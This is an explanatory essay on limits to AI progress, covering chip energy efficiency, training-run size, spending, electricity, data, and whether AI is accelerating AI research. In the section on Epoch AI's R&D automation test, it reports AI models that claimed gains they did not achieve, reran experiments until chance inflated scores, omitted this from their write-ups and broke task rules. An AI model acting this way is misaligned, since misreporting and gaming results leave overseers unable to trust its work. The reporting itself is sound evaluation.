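Arithmetic erases bits because an addition turns two numbers into one, and nobody can recover the two from the answer alone. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, 8 for the number that disappears and a few for intermediate steps. The minimum energy is then about 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J per operation. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and draws up to 1,400 watts, so each operation takes about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ J, roughly ten million times the minimum.

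Even that minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, and could in principle use less energy. Engineers have built such circuits only on a very small scale.

### The limit for ordinary transistors

Almost all processors use CMOS, a technology that represents bits as electric charge and loses most of the stored energy as heat whenever a transistor switches. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

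energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage²)

They then chose a range for each quantity in a chip designed purely for efficiency.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's minimum, plus a margin for storing bits reliably |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and about a tenth switch at once; the upper end allows for control circuits |
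| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One for each transistor that switches |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Between a tenth of today's value and today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing between transistors |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts in 2023 |

At the midpoints of these ranges, the transistors and the wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one and the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which left room for a 207-fold improvement.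 One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

Newer chips have used up little of the estimated room for improvement. The GB300 performs about 1.8 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 160-fold improvement. At 4 bits, the remaining factor is about 440. The factors differ because going from 16 bits to 4 makes the GB300 only six times as fast, while the estimate assumes a 16-fold saving in energy per operation. Nvidia says its newer Rubin chips deliver up to twice the previous generation's training throughput per watt, which would roughly halve both factors.

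At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a 160-fold improvement would take about 15 years. But the GB300, which arrived three years after the H100, improved 16-bit efficiency by only about a quarter, compared with the 2.7-fold improvement expected from the trend. Its larger gains came from 4-bit arithmetic, which fits Dettmers's complaint about one-off savings better than it fits a steady trend.

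The estimate may be too pessimistic because it leaves out reversible circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory, or too optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. By Ho and colleagues' own figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule, while reading one 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 trillionths, more than 500 times as much. A chip that can't reuse each number many times uses most of its energy to move data.

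*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a 2023 talk from Sandia, a US national laboratory, put the low-level energy efficiency of conventional CMOS only about 10× from its limits. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, CMOS would reach those limits in about seven years. Because the estimate is for low-level efficiency, it may not include savings from better circuit design. The speaker was also presenting reversible chips as the way forward.

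A limit on energy efficiency would eventually limit how cheap computation could get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it at full power for five years cost about $3,000 at US industrial electricity rates. The chip's price could therefore fall tenfold before electricity cost as much as the hardware. Beyond that point, the price of a FLOP would depend mainly on energy efficiency and the price of electricity.

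### How large a single training run can get

A developer with unlimited chips and electricity would still have trouble finishing a very large training run in a reasonable time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled this problem for three-month runs. Two parts of training must happen in order, however many chips are used. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it, and each update to the parameters builds on the previous update. Developers can make fewer updates by using larger batches of text, but only up to a critical batch size, beyond which more text barely improves each update.

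These sequences set a minimum time for each update. A model with 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications, needs 400 consecutive steps for one forward and one backward pass. If starting the work on a chip and sending the result across the network take at least 9 microseconds per step, each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion updates fit into three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can train on about 8.7 quadrillion tokens, and at 20 tokens per parameter it can have about 430 trillion parameters. Multiplying the number of tokens by the number of parameters, and then by six, gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore put the absolute limit at around 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips the developer buys.

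Efficiency would suffer long before that. When more chips share the same work, each does less arithmetic for every byte it receives. With the networks that most developers used in 2024, utilization would begin to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding chips would still help, but each would contribute less. For example, if utilization falls with the cube root of the number of chips, a cluster eight times as large runs at half the utilization and does four times as much work. The fastest networks already on sale in 2024 could delay this decline until about 10³⁰ FLOP.

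The absolute limit depends heavily on how people train models. It rises with the square of both the batch size and the length of the run, so training for six months instead of three allows four times as much compute, and batches ten times larger allow a hundred times as much. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with about the sixth root of training compute, though other researchers had found something closer to the cube root. Under optimistic assumptions about batch sizes and model shapes, the point at which utilization starts to fall would rise by about three orders of magnitude, while faster connections alone would raise it by at most two.

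Using a mixture-of-experts model could raise or lower the amount of compute at which the decline begins. In the same calculation, a model that uses one in 32 experts for each token reaches the decline at 1/32 of the compute if its batch size stays the same. Making the batches about six times larger would offset that reduction.

A 2024 estimate put the decline in utilization about three years away. If the largest runs passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and keep growing 5× a year, they will reach 10²⁸ around 2028 and 10³¹ around 2032. Since the 2024 estimate, 72-chip GB300 racks have let many more chips share a layer before they need the slower network. Developers also spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, where thousands of attempts can run at once with little communication between them, though the updates that follow still have to happen in order.

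### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's 2025 essay estimates, in orders of magnitude, how far effective compute could rise without human constraints such as regulation. Forethought presents the estimates as a rough research note.

| Source of growth | Remaining room | How Forethought gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Compares models with human learning, then adds room for better data and algorithms |
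| Chip technology | About 2 with CMOS, about 6 in total near the Landauer limit | Takes the 200-fold CMOS estimate, then assumes 10 erased bits per operation |
| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, about 14 with all the sun's energy | Scales up the electricity available to AI chips |

Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Their share could grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Together, these increases could allow chip production to grow by a factor of about 300,000. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would add a further factor of a billion.

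The chip technology figure starts from 10¹³ operations per joule, which the GB300 reaches only at 4 bits, although the limit is for 8 bits. Using the GB300's 8-bit efficiency widens the gap from six and a half to seven orders of magnitude. This correction matters little compared with the assumption that engineers could ever get close to the Landauer limit.

The rows add up to 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the sun's energy. A single training run couldn't use all of that gain because of the limits on data movement. Six orders of magnitude from better chips and five from more chips would turn a run of 10²⁷ FLOP into one of 10³⁸, ten million times the 10³¹ limit. The extra chips could train many models separately or serve customers, but they couldn't all speed up one run of the current kind.

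The software estimate is the largest for any single source on Earth. Methods would take about 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude at 3× a year, or about 60 years at 1.57× a year, the rate measured in small runs.

### Human learning as a reference

Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. It assumes that training computation would keep growing as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. It also assumes that each of GPT-6's computations would be as useful as a human one. On these assumptions, people would learn with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6.

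It adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and their learning material could be much better. Brains also have to satisfy biological constraints, and evolution searches blindly, so it is unlikely to have found the best learning method. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The assumed training compute for GPT-6 was much too high. Even 100,000 GB300s running at their full 8-bit speed for six months would perform only about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-6 Astra used closer to 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap to human learning is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total software estimate falls to between 7 and 13 orders of magnitude.

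Training Chinchilla took a known amount of compute, more than half of the human figure, but the model could do far less than an educated adult. This suggests that much better learning methods are possible. How much better is uncertain, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity counts as computation. Estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude, and the comparison changes by the same factor.

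People and language models also learn different things. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, along with years of sight, touch and correction from others. A language model trains on trillions of tokens and can answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages. If learning such a broad range of subjects takes a lot of computation, even an excellent method would need more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime to match a current model.

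A harder objection is that the lifetime figure leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a layout, learning rules and instincts that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. If those years count as training, human learning no longer looks efficient. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, while an adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. The genome is far too small to specify each connection, so people inherit something more like an architecture and a training recipe than a finished model.

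It is reasonable to leave out evolution when comparing human learning with a single training run, just as developers leave the invention of the transformer out of each model's training compute. But predictions of progress need to account for it, because the human example shows what a very good recipe could achieve, not how much research it would take to find one. Such a recipe might also run badly on GPUs, which have to fetch information from memory, while the brain stores it in the same place where it computes.

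The brain's advantage seems to be much more in learning than in energy per operation. It runs on about 20 watts, so if it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only about five times the GB300's 4-bit efficiency. Sandia similarly estimates that the practical CMOS limit for 8-bit arithmetic is close to the energy the brain uses each time a synapse fires.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

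Better hardware cannot change a mathematical limit. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. The textbook method for two n × n grids takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each grid into four blocks and found a way to multiply the grids using seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying the same method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

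Mathematicians call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication. By 2024 they had shown that it was at most about 2.371. Many expected it to be 2, since any method has to produce n² numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI showed in October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, was possible, and proved in November that no method can do better.

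The November proof works by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4, mathematicians could use it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually shrink the network below a minimum that OpenAI proved separately, so no such algorithm can exist. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he had not expected any bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

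An exponent describes how the work grows as n becomes very large, and it leaves out constant factors, however large. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit method whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4. It computes c + 2 products of polynomials with c multiplications on slightly longer inputs, and repeats this over many variables. With c = 10 the exponent can approach 2.37, and with c = 100 it can approach 2.26. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its overhead is too large for any input people would use in practice.

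OpenAI's theorem also proves that multiplying two n × n grids of numbers, whatever their size, takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 10,000 × 10,000 grids, that minimum is about 500 million, while the textbook method takes a trillion. The proven minimum is 2,000 times lower than the textbook count, and it gives little indication of how much a practical method could save. At this size, raising the exponent from 2 to 2.25 increases the count by a factor of only 10.

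Real savings are much smaller because chips also have to move data. One round of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications but adds extra grids that the chip must write to memory and read back. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) calculates that the method needs fewer operations for grids from 16 by 16 upwards. But in the earlier work it lists on ordinary processors and GPUs, the size at which the method became faster ranged from 896 to 20,000. In *FalconGEMM* (2026), Zhu, Cao and colleagues reduced the extra memory traffic and beat standard libraries by about 8% to 18% on several processors and GPUs. Average gains were 11% to 18% when their software processed prompts for three AI models.

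The theorem is also about the exact product of any two grids, which neural networks do not need. They work with rounded numbers, and mixture-of-experts models skip most of their parameters for each token. More importantly, the amount of computation in one matrix multiplication does not determine how many a model needs to learn something. LSTMs and transformers both rely on matrix multiplication, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would need thousands of times more compute to match a large transformer. To establish a comparable limit on training, a theorem would have to show how much data or computation any learning method needs to reach a given ability.

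### Limits on cost and limits on capability

Limits on energy, data movement and matrix multiplication make computation expensive or slow, but they don't set a maximum level of ability. Capability can be limited even with unlimited computation. For example, no model could predict a fair coin toss, or diagnose an illness from the result of a test that nobody had carried out. In the Chinchilla formula, the irreducible loss is the limit for predicting text. Starting from Chinchilla's scale, improving software by 12 orders of magnitude would bring the loss within about 0.003 nats of that limit. Prediction of ordinary text could therefore get close to its best possible level long before computation reached its physical limits. Nobody has measured a comparable limit for work such as designing a drug or running a company, and it can't be estimated from the physics of chips.

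## What could slow the gains before those limits?

Developers could run short of money, electricity, chips or training text long before their machines reach physical limits. Each shortage would slow progress without stopping it. Spending growth will probably slow first, because if spending kept growing at its 2026 rate, it would take up more than a fifth of the US economy by 2030. Slower growth in compute would also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. AI could offset some of that slowdown by doing more of the research itself, but the evidence that it can is mixed.

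### Spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in capital projects and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the about $640 billion they planned in January. Not all of this goes to AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested in the third quarter.

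The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after paying for capital investments, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Three of them had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, according to 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
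| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Alphabet's figure looks worse than AI spending alone would make it, because the company also paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of chips to sell. Its shares still fell more than 12% in a day. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes investors as increasingly wary of data-center spending. The credit-rating company S&P expects six of the largest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

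Customers are buying much of what the companies build. Google's cloud revenue grew 103% over the year, Microsoft's 48% and Amazon's 39%. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it couldn't cut back quickly. Some of the planned profits depend on efficiency gains. Meta told investors that its Muse models are very expensive to run and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

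If the four companies' spending kept growing 84% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, so growth has to slow within about four years. Slower growth would still allow a lot of progress, since effective compute grew about 4.5× a year on constant spending in the earlier budget example. At that rate, halving the budget once would set a developer back between five and six months. But both figures depend on methods continuing to improve 3× a year, which becomes less likely if research budgets shrink too.

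### Electricity

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's total power use in the tens of gigawatts. For comparison, peak demand is about 7 gigawatts in New Zealand and 31 gigawatts in New York State. Epoch AI also finds that the record power use for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, or 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. These rates imply that each watt at the record sites delivers about 40% more computing every year.

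An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If that continued, the largest one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A 9-gigawatt site running Nvidia's GB300 chips could support a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP over three months. Each chip draws up to 1,400 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for cooling, networking and everything else in the building, so the site could run about 2.6 million chips. The estimate assumes they run at 20% of their peak 8-bit speed. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year until 2030, the total would be nearly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

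If training compute passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and kept growing 5× a year, it would reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, four times what the site could supply. Developers could close that gap by training for longer or by splitting a run between sites, but both are harder than adding chips at one site. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* similarly estimated that power would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and would become a constraint before chip production, data or communication delays did.

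Electricity could therefore start to slow the growth of the largest training runs around 2030. It wouldn't stop progress, because better chips would still get more computing out of a fixed supply. In its later report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI looked at each of the main bottlenecks and judged that developers could probably overcome all of them.

### Chip supply

The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly 6×, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not reported any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

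The 2.5× figure combines cheaper computing with higher spending. If performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, spending on chips must have grown about 1.7× a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). If that spending stopped growing, the capacity added each year would still grow 49% a year.

Factories have also limited the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. The industry could make enough processors. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-center capacity late. But supply can also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

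Leading developers have so far increased their computing power faster than the world's total supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the capacity installed worldwide in 2025 was 2.7 times the previous year's. This can't last indefinitely. If a developer has a tenth of the world's AI compute and grows 4× a year while the total grows 2.5×, it will have half the total in about three and a half years and all of it in about five. After that, its compute can grow only as fast as the total.

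A developer can also put a larger share of its compute into a single training run, but it needs the rest for customers and experiments. Limited chip supply could therefore slow the growth of training compute from 5× a year to about 2.5×, probably around the end of the decade. A war or an accident that closed the few factories able to make these chips would slow growth more, and much more suddenly.

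### Training text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of public text worth training on, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted for differences in quality and for the benefit of training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

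The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter can be used to estimate when developers would run out of training data. Under this rule, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters, so its training would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing 5× a year, they will reach that size in 2028. The date would be 2027 with 100 trillion tokens and 2030 with 1,000 trillion. Developers who train small models on more tokens per parameter, to make them cheaper to run, would run out sooner.

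Much of the benefit of more text would already be gone by then. In the original Chinchilla fit, going from 1.4 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the best achievable loss from about 1.84 to about 1.72, only 0.03 above the minimum the fit predicts. A text shortage would therefore come at about the same time as the formula's diminishing returns, so the two would be hard to tell apart.

Running out of public text would end one source of improvement but do little to slow the others. For example, GPT-5 seems to have improved on GPT-4o without a new base model. Reinforcement learning needs problems instead of text. The model must be able to solve them sometimes, and a program or a person must be able to check the answers. Developers can write or generate more of these problems, but nobody has published an estimate of how many useful ones there could be. Suitable problems are scarcest in fields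 such as management and policy, where it can take years to find out whether an answer was right.

### How a compute slowdown would affect better methods

Researchers find out which methods work by training models with them, so progress on methods could slow if spending on compute stalled. Suppose a developer tests each idea with 1% of the compute of its largest run, and reserves ten times that run's compute for experiments. It can test 1,000 ideas. If the next model takes ten times as much compute but the compute for experiments stays the same, the developer can test only 100 ideas at the same relative scale. It could use smaller tests, but many ideas that look good in small runs fail in large ones.

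If growth in compute slowed, existing methods would also yield less, because the largest gains increase with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues note that the training compute of notable models has risen about 4.1× a year, and suggest that this may explain why measured progress in methods looks regular. On that view, the steady trend comes more from growth in compute than from a steady supply of new ideas, and it would slow when compute growth slowed.

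Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built these connections into a forecast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on training compute and methods, and that progress in methods depends on investment in compute. Both horizons and compute grew at roughly constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. They showed that, under these assumptions, the growth rate of horizons must be proportional to that of compute. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows more slowly in later years, they forecast that models able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation would suggest.

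The table applies the same rule to an example in which training compute grows 5× a year, methods improve 3× a year and time horizons double every 3.6 months. Growth rates are compared using their logarithms, so a fall from 5× to 2.5× a year leaves 57% of the original rate (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5).

| Yearly growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute if methods still improve 3× | Growth in effective compute if methods slow in proportion | Doubling time of horizons if methods slow in proportion |
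|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 15× | 15× | 3.6 months |
| 2.5×, as for new chip capacity | 7.5× | 4.7× | 6.3 months |
| 1.49×, as for constant spending | 4.5× | 2.0× | 14.5 months |
| No growth | 3× | no growth | no doubling |

If methods depend on compute this strongly, losing the growth in spending would slow the gains far more than in the earlier budget example. Effective compute would double each year instead of rising 4.5×. The rule describes the long run, so even in the last row's scenario, research would not halt as soon as compute stopped growing. With constant resources, researchers would still find improvements, but each would take longer than the one before.

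Recent progress fits the rule poorly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that time horizons have been doubling faster than they did before 2025, and that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration it measured at Anthropic. Something else must have changed, such as the spread of reinforcement learning or AI's help with research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out of their model the possibility that AI research speeds itself up.

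### Falling research productivity

Even with enough chips, progress may become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured this effect across several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They started from a simple identity:

yearly improvement = research productivity × number of researchers

Moore's law is the clearest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip rose about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, doubling every two years. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers working on chips (research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers) rose by a factor of 18. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, or by half every decade. The paper also found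 that research productivity fell in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

The trend in chips lasted anyway because companies kept hiring more researchers. Transistor density doubled about five times a decade, so research productivity fell by around 13% with each doubling. If AI training methods followed the same pattern while improving 3× a year, research productivity would fall about 20% a year. Developers would have to increase their research effort by about 25% a year to maintain the pace. If they kept effort constant, the yearly gain would shrink from 3× to roughly 2.4×, then 2.1× and 1.9×.

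So falling productivity could cause a noticeable slowdown within a few years of research budgets levelling off. It hasn't done so yet because developers have raised their effort much faster than 25% a year. For example, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose by about 80% from 2024 to 2025. The 13% decline is for chip research, though, and language model research has too short a record to show whether its productivity is falling faster or slower than that.

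### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

If the number of human researchers can't grow fast enough, AI systems might do some of their work. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that this has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use.

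The main measurement was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

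METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of research work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Better methods are only one source of progress, and larger training runs are another. If each normally supplies half the growth, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Methods in turn depend on both labor and experiments.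 If the two matter equally, then

progress in methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

and tripling that progress through labor alone takes nine times as much labor. Cotra starts from a range of two to three times for methods, which gives four to nine times for labor. She then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12×. Such reports are weak evidence, however. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had in fact made them 19% slower.

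Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Cotra's kind of calculation gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in software ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling the rate of progress takes about seven times the labor if research compute stays fixed, but only three times if compute triples too. When both triple, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration, measured in logarithms, and compute for 45%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. If growth in chips stopped, much of the speed-up would disappear, which limits how far AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

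### Evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more optimistic in an interview described by The News International in November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

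Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something useful on their own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

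On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. That fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements that broke the rules, and Sol apparently got even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which makes a useless method look good. If luck alone typically moves a score by one point, the best of 20 runs will be almost two points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and Sol's left them out, so a person had to check everything.

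The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't fully match its result. The models therefore struggled to carry out the method even when they had the right idea. However, the test covers only one method, and its main results come from models that were no longer the best available when Epoch AI published the results.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because METR measured people working with AI, while Epoch AI measured AI working alone. Suppose writing code and running experiments take up 80% of a researcher's time, and AI does that part ten times faster but can't help with the rest. The researcher then finishes in 28% of the time (20% + 8%), which is 3.6 times as fast, even if the AI contributes no original ideas. In a related finding, Epoch AI reported that among contributors to OpenAI's Codex software,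 the share of working days on which they merged code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

By the same arithmetic, if AI did that 80% of the work instantly, the researcher would work at most five times as fast until AI could also choose which ideas to pursue and judge the results. The difference between Anthropic and DeepMind is harder to explain. They may differ in how they use AI or how they measure progress, but their published figures aren't detailed enough to tell.

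### Dividing research among millions of AI workers

If AI could eventually do all of the research, a developer could run millions of copies of it, and each improvement in methods would let the developer run more copies on the same chips. In the usual economic models, this feedback loop can accelerate without limit. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's figures leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

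Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that those models leave something out. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods. Two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery twice, and the second copy is nearly worthless. More researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls the tools for doing this parallelization technology, and treats it as a limit of its own:

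effective research = the smaller of the research inputs and the amount that current tools can use in parallel

Suppose a developer's AI workforce grows tenfold every year, but better coordination tools only double the number of workers the developer can use productively each year. If the developer can use all of them at the start, then after three years it has 1,000 times as many workers but can use only eight times as many.

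Experiments also have steps that must happen in order. If each round of a project depends on the last and takes three weeks of training, ten rounds take thirty weeks, no matter how many researchers work on it. More chips allow more projects at once, but only faster chips or shorter experiments would finish any one project sooner. A developer couldn't avoid the wait by trying everything at once, either. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters has so many possible settings, even at one bit per parameter, that storing them all would take more space than light could cross in the age of the universe.

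What happens after full automation depends on how fast the tools for dividing work improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, research accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, research still accelerates, but later and more gradually.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it keep accelerating.

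AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge, don't need years of training and can share code and experiment records directly, so switching from human to machine research could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

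None of the three cases stops progress. The limit Trammell describes would begin to matter only once AI researchers far outnumbered human ones, and he gives no date for that. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed time and measuring when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.
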